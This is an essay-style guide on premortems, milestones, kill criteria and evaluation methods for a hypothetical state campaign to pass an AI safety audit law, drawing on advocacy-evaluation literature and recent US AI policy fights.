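The sponsor tripwire shows what the premortem added to the campaign's existing criteria. By 1 February 2028 it is too late to find another sponsor, but in November the campaign still has three months. The written agreement matters because a friendly legislator can say encouraging things for a year without committing to the bill. Duke's sales rule about getting an executive in the room works in a similar way. *Kill Criteria*, by elliotrobia, quotes a version from Duke's book in which sellers at the software company mParticle offered to bring one of their executives to the next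 meeting if the customer would do the same. If the customer declined, the sellers learned something about its interest that friendly conversation would not have revealed. Asking a legislator in October to put her name to the bill tests her commitment in the same way.

Many teams running a premortem would discard the committee chair's refusal as a cause of failure. The Alliance for Decision Education tells teams to discard any scenario they have no control over, which is reasonable when the purpose is to improve the plan. For stopping rules, though, this would remove some of the most useful causes, because a campaign that can't change the chair's mind can still notice that there has been no vote and stop spending money on a bill that won't advance.

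The tendency to blame outside causes therefore harms a list of stopping rules less than it harms a plan, but it can still distort the sorting. The team will be tempted to classify the chair's refusal as beyond its control, even though the chair had disliked the sponsor for years and the campaign could have picked another one. Whoever does the sorting, preferably someone not on the staff, should ask what the team could have done about each outside cause six months earlier.

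The flood doesn't lead to a criterion, but it is still worth writing down. If a flood happens, the campaign will have met its failure criterion, and its staff should say that it failed because of the flood. The funder can take the bad luck into account when deciding whether to fund the staff again.

### The campaign that wins and does harm

A team that hears "the campaign has failed" will probably assume that the bill died. The leader should therefore run another round, this time announcing that the governor signed the law and everyone in the room now regrets campaigning for it.

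One answer might be that, to get the bill through committee, the sponsor accepted a clause that made a clean audit a defence in court. The auditors checked only whether each developer had followed its own published framework, so one developer wrote an undemanding framework and followed it fully. Its model then caused serious damage, and the people harmed could not recover anything, even though the campaign had met its own success criterion.

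The campaign can watch for this because the cause is visible in the bill's text before the final vote. Many other harms would appear only years after the campaign had closed, which makes criteria for harm hard to write. The premortem may also lead the funder to change the success criterion so that a law with such a clause doesn't count.

The team can also imagine having stopped too early. Klein's ShadowBox Training course, *The Power of Pre-mortems*, includes a "Double-Barreled" version for balancing risk against inaction. For the audit campaign, the leader could announce that the campaign closed in March 2028 for lack of a sponsor, and that the state passed an audit law in May anyway. Somebody who knows the legislature might explain that a member had added the audit requirement to another AI bill introduced before the deadline. The kill criterion did not cover this route, and the funder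 and staff can decide in advance whether such an amendment would count. This round is a useful check against false stops, because a premortem in which the team imagines only defeat will tend to produce reasons to stop.

### Which causes to keep, and who sees them

Real premortems produce far more than six causes. If the audit campaign came up with 32, the average at Savannah River, and turned half of them into tripwires, its board would spend much of the two years in review meetings. EFCOG narrows the list by giving each person three sticky notes to put on the risks that worry them most. The campaign could count the votes and write criteria for the top four or five usable causes, but it should keep the rest on the list for the team to reread every few months.

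A written list of a campaign's weaknesses would help its opponents. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) describe the same problem in US defence policy in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*. Miller led a team of outside critics that reviewed about two dozen military concepts between 2002 and 2007, and they report that the team learned something new from every premortem. But they warn that internal opponents can use the results to attack a plan, that a leak to the press or Congress can undermine support for it, and that some participants will use the exercise to water the plan down. They therefore held their premortems quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record.

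An advocacy group that wants to be held to its criteria can't go that far, but it can keep the list separate from the criteria. The audit campaign's team could keep its imagined causes of failure private, including any frank remarks about the sponsor and the committee chair, and give the outside body only the resulting states, dates and consequences.

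## Milestones taken from a theory of change

A *theory of change* is the chain of steps by which a project expects its activities to produce the outcome it wants. A *milestone* is one of those steps with a measure and a date attached. Milestones let a funder check a two-year campaign to pass a law several times before anyone knows whether the law will pass.

### Writing the chain

People often draw a theory of change as boxes joined by arrows, with labels like "raise awareness" and "build political will". Such a diagram is hard to test because it makes no claim that could turn out to be false. An easy way to get testable claims is to start from an activity and keep adding "so that". For example, staff meet committee members *so that* the members come to support audits, *so that* one of them sponsors a bill. If a "so that" sounds implausible, the chain is probably missing a step.

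For the audit campaign, the chain might be:

1. If staff meet the members of the committee that handles technology bills, some undecided members will come to support an audit requirement.
2. If enough members support it, one of them will sponsor a bill.
3. If a member introduces the bill in time, the chair will hold a vote and the committee will approve it.
4. If the committee approves the bill, both chambers will pass it with the audit requirement intact.
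5. If both chambers pass it, the governor will sign it.
6. If it becomes law, the state will enforce it and developers will hire auditors.
7. If auditors check developers, the developers will keep to their safety frameworks more closely.

The legislature's rules fix the order of the middle steps. Most advocacy is less orderly. *The Advocacy Strategy Framework* (Coffman and Beer, 2015) offers a one-page tool with six questions for stating a theory of change without assuming that progress is linear.

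### Activities, interim outcomes and final outcomes

The chain mixes what the campaign does with what other people do in response. *A User's Guide to Advocacy Evaluation Planning* (Julia Coffman, Harvard Family Research Project, 2009) separates the two. *Activities* are what the advocates do, such as holding meetings or publishing research, and counts of them are "measures of effort". *Interim outcomes* are changes in other people that have to happen before the policy goal can be reached, such as a legislator changing position, and measures of these are "measures of effect". The final outcomes follow, which for the audit campaign are a law and then safer conduct by developers.

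Buffardi, Hearn and Tilley (2017), in *Refining advocacy assessment*, point out that an action can be a tactic in one campaign and an intended outcome in another. It is an activity when the campaign's director testifies at a hearing that was already scheduled, but an interim outcome when the committee chair schedules a hearing on audits because three members asked for one. An event is an activity if the campaign could have done it alone, with enough money and nobody else's agreement.

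Coffman gives two reasons for measuring interim outcomes. It shows progress towards goals that may take years, and it keeps an evaluator from unfairly judging a whole campaign a failure because it did not achieve its policy goal. The second reason is sound for evaluation, but a campaign that has won over four legislators and lost its bill has still missed its success criterion.

### What makes a good milestone

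A good milestone is one that a project on course should usually pass and a failing project should usually miss. "The governor has publicly promised to sign the bill by June 2027" is a poor milestone because almost every campaign would miss it, including those that go on to win.

A count of meetings is a poor milestone for the opposite reason. Suppose the audit campaign sets a target of 60 meetings with legislators in 2027. It will reach 60 whether it is going well or badly, because meetings depend mainly on staff time and legislators' politeness. A failing campaign may even hold more, since undecided legislators can keep asking for meetings that committed ones don't need.

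In *Lessons About Evaluating Health-Coverage Advocacy Across Multiple Campaigns and Foundations*, Foster, Harrington and colleagues (2016) counted 822 activities by seven state advocacy groups over three years, about 117 per state. They concluded that evaluators cannot use the quantity of activity to argue that a campaign contributed to a policy change. In *Advocacy Evaluation*, Devlin-Foltz and Fagen (2012) propose asking "so what?" of every measure, meaning whether reaching it would tell us something we really need to know. They still think meetings are worth counting. A campaign that has held none by June is in trouble, but a count of meetings can't show that anybody has been persuaded.

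A campaign can also achieve its interim outcomes and still fail. Foster and colleagues describe advocates in Texas who wanted the state to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They argued from the state's economic interests and won support from groups ranging from religious organisations to chambers of commerce. Similar efforts seemed to help in other states, but Texas refused because its elected officials saw the question in purely political terms. A milestone such as "ten business groups endorse expansion" would have measured an effect of the campaign, and the Texas advocates would have met it easily, but the groups they had persuaded did not make the decision.

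There is some evidence about which signs help predict a state bill's progress. Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle (2018), in *How Predictable is Your State?*, trained statistical models on over a million state bills to predict which would reach the floor, meaning a vote or passage in the chamber where they began. On average 41% did, and most of the rest stalled in committee. Using only information available around the time of introduction, the models were right 86% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing the more common result in each state. Adding later events, such as amendments and the committee's decision, raised accuracy to 94%.

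Later milestones are more informative but less useful for deciding whether to stop, because by then the campaign has spent most of its money. A campaign needs a few early milestones, even though they are imperfect, followed by later ones that are more reliable.

The same research suggests how to choose a sponsor. Sponsors' membership of the committee had a median importance rank of 6 across the states (1 being the most important), while the number of sponsors ranked 28. The ranks come from two separate models, so the comparison is rough, but it favours one sponsor on the right committee over a long list of sponsors. States also differ a lot. Having sponsors from both parties was among the five most informative features in Virginia but ranked below 200 in Minnesota, so the campaign should look at its own state's record before borrowing another state's milestones.

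### The audit campaign's milestones

Suppose the technology committee has eleven members, three of whom already favour audits, and its chair has not taken a position. The table lists the steps in the chain as milestones, with the dates the campaign has already set for securing a sponsor, the bill's introduction and the committee vote.

| Step | What counts as reaching it | Date | If missed |
|---|---|---|---|
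| First meetings | Five of the eleven committee members tell an outside interviewer that they would vote for an audit requirement. | 30 June 2027 | Tripwire |
| Chair | The chair tells the interviewer that she would put a bill with an audit requirement to a vote. | 30 June 2027 | Tripwire |
| Sponsor | A majority-party member who sits on the committee agrees in writing to introduce the bill. | 1 November 2027 | Tripwire |
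| Introduction | A majority-party member has introduced the bill. | 1 February 2028 | Kill criterion |
| Committee vote | The committee approves the bill with its audit requirement. | 15 April 2028 | Kill criterion |
| Passage | Both chambers pass the bill with its audit requirement. | 31 May 2028 | Tripwire |
| Signature | The governor signs a law that meets the success criterion. | 31 December 2028 | Funding ends anyway |
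| Enforcement | Every developer the law covers has had an independent audit, or the state has acted against it. | 31 December 2030 | Campaign already closed |
| Safer conduct | Developers have fixed at least half of the breaches that the first audits found. | 31 December 2031 | Campaign already closed |

The first row measures what the meetings achieved rather than how many were held. It relies on an outside interviewer because advocates may judge the results too generously. Coffman's guide describes "policymaker ratings", in which advocates score each legislator's support and influence, and their own confidence in those scores. This method is inexpensive and draws on what advocates know. But when Foster and colleagues compared ratings of advocacy groups' skills, the groups tended to score themselves somewhat higher than outsiders did. Advocates may be similarly optimistic when they rate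 legislators.

Coffman's "bellwether" interviews are a useful model for outsiders. The interviewer talks to influential people, at least half of whom have no special connection to the issue, and doesn't tell them beforehand which issue the interview is about. The interviewer first asks which three issues are at the top of the policy agenda. If committee members don't mention AI before the interviewer does, the campaign learns that its meetings made little impression.

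Illinois's audit law shows how easily a kill date can be set too early. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 24 January 2025 a senator introduced the bill that became the law. The X Radio, a local news outlet, reports that its sponsor was introducing it in committee on 13 May 2026, almost sixteen months later. Both chambers had passed it by 29 May. Under the audit campaign's kill criterion of 15 April, a campaign for that bill would have been closing down while the bill was advancing. Before fixing the date, the funder should look up when committees in its own state approved the bills that later became law. If many were approved in May, 15 April should be a tripwire, and the kill criterion should come later.

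The last two rows fall after the campaign has ended. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law's requirements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Audits become compulsory in January 2028, eighteen months after the governor signed the law. With the same delay, a law signed in mid-2028 would require audits from 2030. The funder would have to pay someone a small sum to check these milestones. The results would come too late to affect the campaign, but they could affect whether the funder pays for a similar one in another state.

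The measure of safer conduct is also the weakest in the table, because a low number of breaches could mean either that developers are careful or that auditors are lax. Counting how many known breaches developers have fixed avoids part of this problem, but it still depends on auditors finding the breaches.

### The hardest link first

In *Tackle the Monkey First* (2016), Astro Teller, the head of X, Google's former research lab for ambitious technology projects, imagines a team that has to teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal. The team should start with the monkey, because the pedestal is worthless if the monkey can't be trained. Teller expects some people to build the pedestal first anyway, because the boss will eventually ask for an update and they will want something to show.

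Teller's real example is Foghorn, a project to turn seawater into carbon-neutral fuel. Making the fuel was relatively straightforward, but the hard part was making it cheaply enough to compete. X would stop investing if the team could not show within five years that this was possible. The team worked on the cost problem and eventually ended its own project. Annie Duke uses Teller's image in *Quit*. She adds that people also turn to pedestals after they have tried the monkey and found it difficult, according to notes in Coaching for Leaders' *How to Quit Bad Stuff Faster, with Annie Duke*.

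To find the hardest step, the funder and staff can estimate each step's chance of success, assuming the earlier ones have succeeded. Suppose they put the chance of finding a sponsor at 70%, committee approval at 30%, passage through both chambers with the audit requirement intact at 60%, and the governor's signature at 80%. Multiplying these gives about a 10% chance that all four steps succeed. Making the sponsor certain would raise this to about 14%, while doubling the chance of committee approval would raise it to about 20%.

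These figures are guesses, but there are good reasons to think the hardest link is getting the committee to approve a bill that still includes the audit requirement. Most state bills that fail to reach the floor stall in committee. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* also notes that, apart from the audit, the California, New York and Illinois laws have nearly identical definitions and requirements, so a chair who wants to act on AI without a fight can copy California's law and leave out the audit.

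The step where a bill is most likely to fail could be different in another state. New York's audit requirement passed the legislature but was dropped in the negotiations that followed, so a campaign there should have worried more about the governor. Illinois may have been unusually easy, since The X Radio reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill throughout and that it passed the House 110–0.

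The audit campaign can't get a committee vote in its first months, but it can find out early whether one is likely. The chair's milestone is therefore set for June 2027, before the search for a sponsor ends. The campaign's pedestals, the easier tasks that don't show whether a vote is likely, include a website, a long report on auditing, and a coalition with forty logos. Drafting a bill from scratch would be another, because the campaign can start from the Illinois text.

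Some pedestals are needed sooner than Teller's advice implies. A committee chair may refuse to discuss a bill she hasn't seen, or may become interested only after local business groups ask her to. An early "no" from her is weaker evidence than an engineer's finding that a fuel costs too much, because she can change her mind. Missing a milestone that depends on her should therefore trigger a review, which could consider whether anything the project can afford would change her answer.

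The chain can also reveal that a campaign is trying to persuade the wrong people. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* describes a coalition that wanted to limit oil shale leasing on public land in the western United States. It was tracking nine conditions for success, including having powerful supporters among the decision-makers. While scoring this condition, the coalition realised that the officials it was courting had no authority over the decision, and it turned to those who did.

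The article's scoring method multiplies the chances of getting a policy onto the agenda, adopted and implemented, but within the adoption stage it averages five conditions, so high scores on some can hide a low score on another. A campaign that scored 5 out of 5 on four conditions and 1 on powerful supporters would average 4.2, even though nobody with power backs the bill. It is safer to score the hardest condition separately.

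### Will the campaign chase the milestones?

People change their behaviour when a measure becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, quotes this as the origin of Goodhart's law. *A Multidimensional Ranking of MPs* (2022) reports that British MPs attended votes and spoke in debates to improve their published statistics.

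*Embedded Agency* lists four ways this can happen, and the audit campaign could run into all of them:

- *Regressional.* The measure tracks the goal only loosely. Some of the five members who say they would vote for audits are people who say yes to everyone.
- *Extremal.* The link breaks down at high values. A bill with five sponsors probably has real support, but one with fifty may have got them by becoming too weak for anyone to object to.
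- *Causal.* The measure goes along with success without producing it. Bills may do well with committee members as sponsors because influential legislators get the good committee seats, in which case recruiting a junior member of the committee would add little.
- *Adversarial.* Someone exploits the measure. Staff could coach friendly members before the outside interviewer calls.

Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, suggests using several measures together, keeping some of them secret, choosing some at random, or choosing them after the event. Choosing them after the event would defeat the purpose of setting criteria in advance, because whoever chose the measures would already know which ones the campaign had passed. Manheim warns that people may find secrecy unfair and lose trust in the system.

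The campaign can still make limited use of secrecy and chance. It can specify in advance that five of the eleven members must support audits, but let the interviewer decide when to call and ask some questions that the staff haven't seen. The interviewer can also ask a few randomly chosen lobbyists and reporters how they expect the committee to vote, since coaching everyone who follows the legislature is much harder than coaching eleven legislators.

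Later milestones in the chain are also harder to game. A campaign can collect polite promises with fairly little effort, but it would struggle to fake a committee vote. Early milestones should therefore have weaker consequences than later ones, so in the table they only trigger reviews.

### Sudden openings

Devlin-Foltz and Fagen warn that rigid plans can make advocates less effective, because political change rarely goes as predicted. *Assessing Advocacy* cites a stronger version of this objection from Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, who argued in 2011 that policymaking is too chaotic for most methods of assessing campaigns to work, and that funders should judge the advocates instead.

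Some of the health campaigns that Foster and colleagues studied were working to get more children insured when the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that states could choose whether to expand Medicaid for adults. In states that were slow to decide, some advocates put their goals for children aside and made expansion their priority. This would have counted against them under milestones about children's coverage, although it was probably a sensible choice.

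Much of the problem comes from milestones that are too specific about how a project will reach its goal. In the campaign to protect Wyoming's mountains from drilling, the main supporter in the US Senate, Craig Thomas, died in 2007. His successor, John Barrasso, took up the bill, and it became law in 2009. A milestone that required the support of "a senator from Wyoming" could still have been met after Thomas died, unlike one that named him. It would also have made clear that the campaign needed another Wyoming senator's support.

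The audit campaign's committee milestone should likewise apply to any bill whose audit requirement meets the success criterion. That would cover the case from its premortem in which a legislator adds audits to another bill. If that happens, the campaign should drop its own bill and support the other one, with the same deadlines.

Staff who want to continue can abuse this flexibility by describing almost any news as an opening. The director should have to name the bill, the people who must now agree to it, and the last date on which they can act. If the director can't name a bill, the news may still lead to an opportunity for somebody eventually, but it doesn't justify excusing the campaign from a milestone.

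### Plans that nobody reopens

A theory of change often helps an organisation win a grant and is then forgotten. *Effective Advocacy Evaluation* (Morariu and Brennan, 2009) reports that only 25% of 211 advocacy organisations had ever evaluated their advocacy, and 17% had worked with an outside evaluator. This suggests that the danger is real, because an organisation that never checks its results has little reason to reread its predictions. But the survey is old and didn't ask about theories of change.

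A short chain is easier to keep using. The diagram for one programme that Foster and colleagues evaluated had six rows and dozens of boxes, which suited a paid evaluation team. The team marked the parts it would concentrate on in the first year, and because of the diagram it had to collect evidence on whether the expected steps had happened. The audit campaign has no evaluation team, so it can probably manage nine milestones at most.

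The milestone dates need to be in the calendar of someone who controls money. If the funder's payments depend on a report about each milestone, somebody will have to open the document. Coffman's guide also recommends an "intense-period debrief", a group discussion held soon after a burst of activity, because advocates are too busy to reflect during it. For the audit campaign, a natural time is early June 2027, just after the legislative session ends. Staff can go through each link in the chain and write down which claims they still believe, before the interviewer reports what the chair and the committee members said.

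## Why political outcomes are hard to score

The audit campaign's funder can use milestones to track how far a bill has advanced, but not to tell whether the campaign caused that progress. The bill could pass because an AI model caused a scandal a week before the vote, or fail because a budget fight used up the session. In either case, the funder would learn little from the result about how well the staff had worked.

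*The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011) makes an influential case that the tools foundations use to evaluate clinics and job training are almost useless for advocacy. It was written by Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, a policy researcher who once worked for a large foundation. If they are entirely right, it is hard to see how anyone could write a sensible success criterion two years ahead.

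### Teles and Schmitt's argument

Teles and Schmitt start from the premise that political results are not proportional to effort. Supporters of health care reform in the United States spent hundreds of millions of dollars over decades, and in 2010 they got the Affordable Care Act. Supporters of cap and trade, a limit on carbon emissions with tradable permits, had a former vice president with an Oscar-winning film, a single plan that many environmental groups backed, and allies in big business, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt suspect the difference may have been mainly luck. Issues can also go years without movement and then move suddenly, so a quiet year is weak evidence that a cause is hopeless.

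Political projects also face opponents who adapt to their tactics, which food banks rarely do. Flooding Congress with phone calls once signalled mass support, but it stopped working when everybody did it. Lawsuits by public interest groups became somewhat less effective after the 1970s as their targets learned to fight back. A tactic that won in Illinois may therefore fail in the next state, where the industry's lobbyists will be ready for it.

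Many political effects appear after the evaluation has ended. The campaign for an Equal Rights Amendment to the US constitution failed, but the courts later delivered much of what it wanted. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 passed but was gradually undone. *Does Money Buy Power* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2007) describes a similar case, in which telephone companies tried to end a 3% federal tax on calls. Their bill looked likely to pass easily but failed, and about six years later they won part of what they wanted through the courts.

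Finally, many people share the credit for a political outcome. Teles and Schmitt say no successful campaign is the work of one organisation, even if many groups present themselves as decisive. Health reform owed something to academic research on medical costs and to political organising that wasn't about health.

Political change can come suddenly and a project's effects can appear late, so funders who set criteria in advance have reason to worry about stopping too early. Shared credit doesn't add to that worry, because the decision to stop depends on whether more money would help. If the deadline for filing bills has passed and the audit campaign has no bill, its funder can judge that without working out how to divide the credit.

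### How often policy changes

To measure how often lobbying ends in any policy change, Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 randomly selected lobbying issues in Washington over four years for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, by Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, describes it as the largest study of its kind.

| Outcome | After two years | After four years |
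|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Policy had changed on 31% of the issues after two years and 41% after four. An individual campaign should expect a lower success rate, because on 22 of the issues rival groups wanted different changes and could not all win. Lobbyists had also been working on about two-thirds of the issues since before the study began, while the audit campaign is new and has two years. State legislatures differ from Congress, but a funder who expects better than a one-in-three chance should have a specific reason.

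The table also gives a rough idea of what a funder would miss by stopping. Of the 68 issues with no change after two years, ten (about one in seven) had changed significantly two years later. A funder who closed every campaign with no change after two years would have left before those ten changes, but would have saved two more years of spending on the other 58.

Few things predicted success. The correlation between a side's total resources and its success was only 0.08 after both two and four years, partly because well-funded groups attracted well-funded opponents, which supports Teles and Schmitt's second premise. The president's position mattered much more. In the researchers' model, people trying to change a policy had about a 24% chance of success within two years if the administration was not defending the policy, and 6% if it was. A governor may not have as much influence, but the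 audit campaign should find out early what its governor thinks of audits.

### Judging the advocates instead

Teles and Schmitt argue that funders should stop scoring single projects. They recommend that a funder spread its money over many groups and strategies, including some odd ones, and judge the return on the whole portfolio over the longest period it can manage. It should assess organisations by whether they adapt when a tactic fails, whether people in their field take them seriously, and whether they have a plan for protecting what they win. They compare the evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who uses judgement built up over years to piece together official reports, gossip and known lies.

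A funder can learn more from the results of a portfolio of campaigns than from a single result. Suppose it backs 20 campaigns, estimating that each has a 10% chance of success. If that estimate is right, the chance that all 20 fail is about 12%. If the true chance of success is 2%, the chance that all 20 fail is about 67%. Twenty losses should therefore worry the funder far more than one. But this calculation assumes that the campaigns succeed or fail independently, and 20 state AI campaigns would not, since a single act of Congress could block them all.

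Trained judgement and long horizons are harder to reconcile with stopping rules. A programme officer who is close enough to a group to judge it well has often come to like it, and the experiments on escalation suggest that people who like a project stay with it too long. Teles and Schmitt recognise part of this problem, warning that friends in the same field rate each other too generously. Their long horizon creates another problem. They rightly point out that a movement can lie in "abeyance" for decades and then revive, but a funder who treats this as a general rule can never count a period without results against a grantee.

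In *A shield not a sword*, an interview with Firetail, a consultancy that evaluates advocacy, Teles said he had meant the article to help advocates "push back against nonsense", such as demands to prove in advance that a plan will work within two or three years. He compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, in which the advocate holds the gun. A campaign has to load the bullet, but chance mostly decides when it fires. He added that people nearly always read too much into political victories, because a group with a terrible strategy may have won by luck. He thinks groups should measure what helps them improve, but he objects to donors turning those measures into an audit.

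That defence has a cost, because an argument that protects a good group from an unreasonable funder protects a bad group equally well.

Professional evaluators replied in the comments on the original Stanford Social Innovation Review article. David Devlin-Foltz agreed that evaluation can rarely establish exactly who caused a change, but said it can help advocates learn which of their assumptions were wrong. Julia Coffman and Tanya Beer objected that the article ignored a decade of work on methods. Lisa Ranghelli pointed to her organisation's reports on advocacy in 13 states, which checked groups' claims with policymakers, other groups and the media. Jackson (2014), in *Evaluation of public policy advocacy*, went further, arguing that advocacy is no harder to evaluate than other development work. His evidence was a five-year evaluation of business lobbying in Tanzania that used interviews,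 surveys and diagnostic tools. From it, the funder learned how skilled the groups were and whether they were making progress, which is useful but easier to show than that they changed a law.

Teles and Schmitt replied with the example of Coffman's guide, the source of the distinction between activities and interim outcomes. The guide lists 43 items from which evaluators build their own model of a campaign. Teles and Schmitt said that evaluators who choose from this list are using judgement and should admit it. They also complained that most such tools track progress but leave out the opposition that a campaign provokes.

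Scoring political outcomes does require judgement, but it matters when that judgement is made. Someone who decides in December 2026 that a committee vote is the outcome to watch could be embarrassed by the result. If they wait until December 2028, after the vote has failed, they can decide that the coalition was what mattered all along.

### Three AI results

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have made developers of the most expensive AI models write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an independent auditor every year. A group that supported the bill might have written this success criterion:

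*By 30 September 2024 the governor has signed SB 1047.*

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The group would have failed, and it would have closed if it had also promised to do so after a veto. But Newsom announced at the same time that he had asked experts to help develop rules for advanced AI. Their report appeared in June 2025. Wiener drew on it for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

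A looser criterion, such as "California has a law on advanced AI safety by the end of 2025", would have overstated the result. It would have counted SB 53 as a complete success, although legislators removed an audit requirement before passing it. A group that cared mainly about audits lost for a second time in 2025. Such a group needed to list the provisions it wanted, mark the essential ones, and allow for a second legislative session.

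An advocacy group that worked on SB 1047 would not know whether that work had led to SB 53. A connection is likely, because the same senator wrote both bills and the veto of SB 1047 led to the expert group that informed SB 53. The fight over SB 1047 may also have alarmed the industry's allies, who tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI.

Opponents of that attempt could have written:

*Congress passes its 2025 budget bill without a ban on state AI laws.*

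Advocates who had defined success as removing the ten-year ban on state AI laws from the bill would have succeeded. Axios (2025) reported that the Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove it. The margin makes the victory look more solid than it was. According to Axios, some Republicans valued their own states' AI laws, some objected that the ban put internet grants at risk, and Senator Marsha Blackburn had just abandoned a compromise with Ted Cruz, who championed the ban. Few of those 99 votes show that a senator would oppose a better-drafted ban.

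By November 2025, Republicans in Congress were circulating new language to block state AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). In December, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). A group that had promised to close once it won would have been gone for five months by then. In June 2026, a draft bill with sponsors from both parties proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

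Extending the deadline would not fix the criterion. As of late November 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding the states, so "no federal statute" would still count as a success. But in May, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law based on notices, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had brought against the Act. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found other states regulating AI more and more, though. A defensive campaign tries to keep something, so its criterion should cover a period and name the other ways of losing it. One such criterion would be "On 31 December of each year from 2025 to 2028, no federal statute, court order or funding condition stops states from enforcing AI safety laws, and no state has weakened one while the federal government was suing over it."

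The midterm elections of November 2026 produced a result that many groups could claim. Public First, a network of political action committees that favours AI safety rules and gets much of its money from Anthropic, called it "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Suppose the network had set this criterion:

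*At least half of the candidates we support win.*

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) names nine candidates whom the network supported. All four Democrats and one of the five Republicans won, which is enough to meet the criterion. But the network would have scored 100% if it had backed only the Democrats and 20% if it had backed only the Republicans. The criterion mainly measured how well Democrats did in a year when they flipped more than 40 House seats.

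Gage gives a similar warning about two populist groups whose 11 targets all lost, because most of the targets were Republicans and a national swing to the Democrats could explain their defeats. The defeat of the exception, California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, is more informative because that swing does not easily explain it.

Polls do not settle how much AI mattered to voters in the 2026 midterms. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, cite a pre-election poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centers as their most important issue. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. A criterion such as "voters care about AI" would be met or missed depending on which question the pollster asked. Journalists also disagree about how much AI affected the results. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped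 the 2026 Midterms*, writes that anger over data centers helped Democrats win, while Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

Hashim also thinks that the election result made strong federal AI legislation much more likely. The safety groups may therefore get the law they wanted even though they did not decide the election. A better criterion would have compared the candidates they supported with similar candidates of the same party whom they didn't support, and separately counted the new members who had promised to vote for particular rules.

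### Contribution analysis

In all three cases, people could use a criterion to record what happened and still disagree about why. A campaign can narrow that disagreement by writing down beforehand what evidence would show that it had made a difference.

John Mayne, a Canadian evaluation specialist, developed *contribution analysis* for public programmes that could not run controlled experiments. It asks whether a programme plausibly helped to bring about a result that also had other causes. Mayne set out six steps, which the audit campaign could follow like this:

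1. Set out the causal question. "Did the campaign pass the law?" has no answer, because legislators pass laws. "Did the campaign help to get an audit requirement into the law?" might have one.
2. Write out the theory of change, with the assumptions behind each step and the other things that could produce the same result. The sponsor might copy the Illinois law unprompted. AI companies might ask for audits themselves, since two of them supported the Illinois bill.
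3. Gather the evidence that already exists, such as committee members' past votes and anything they have said about audits.
4. Put together an account of what the campaign contributed, and look for the steps that a sceptic would doubt.
5. Collect more evidence about those steps. If the weak point is whether meetings changed anyone's mind, interview the members.
6. Revise the account, and go back to step 4 if it is still weak.

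Under Mayne's approach, an evaluator can reasonably conclude that a programme contributed to an outcome if the programme did what it planned, the evidence supports each step from its activities to the outcome, and the evaluator has taken the other main causes into account.

Evaluators often do all of this after the event, but the audit campaign could do the first three steps in December 2026 and preregister them. The list of other causes is the most valuable part, because after a win nobody on the staff will be keen to write one. The method's weakness is that everybody involved wants the account to be true, and a plausible chain of events is easy to write. It also doesn't quantify the campaign's contribution.

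### Process tracing

*Process tracing*, which political scientists use to study causes within a single case, is stricter about evidence. To weigh a claim against its rivals, the researcher asks whether each possible piece of evidence would almost certainly turn up if the claim were true, and whether it might turn up even if the claim were false. The answers sort the evidence into four kinds of test, a scheme from the political scientist Stephen Van Evera.

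The table applies them to the claim that the audit campaign got the audit requirement into the bill.

| Test | Evidence | If found | If missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | Staff gave the sponsor audit language before any draft of the bill contained it. | The claim survives, but is not proved. | The claim is almost certainly false. |
| Smoking gun | The bill contains a clause that the campaign's lawyer wrote and that no earlier text has. | Strong support. | Little changes. |
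| Straw in the wind | The sponsor thanks the campaign in a speech. | Slight support. | Slight doubt. |
| Doubly decisive | The legislature's complete drafting record shows that the audit section came from the campaign. | The claim is almost certainly true. | The claim is almost certainly false. |

The second row needs care because the campaign plans to start from the Illinois text, so a bill that matches its draft might simply match Illinois. The campaign can distinguish the two only by looking for wording it added itself. The last row depends on a record that many legislatures do not keep or will not release, so real campaigns should not expect evidence of that quality.

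To use these tests in advance, the campaign writes down its claim and the rival explanations, lists the evidence it would expect to find if each were true, sorts that evidence into the four kinds, and names who will look for it and where. That person then reports on everything on the list, including what they did not find. Some of this work has to happen early, because nobody can establish in 2028 what the sponsor thought about audits in January 2027 unless somebody asked her then.

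Evaluators underuse opponents as a source. An industry lobbyist has no reason to flatter the campaign and often knows which argument or meeting hurt the industry's position. Some opponents will refuse to talk, but an interviewer who waits until the legislative session is over may get a frank answer.

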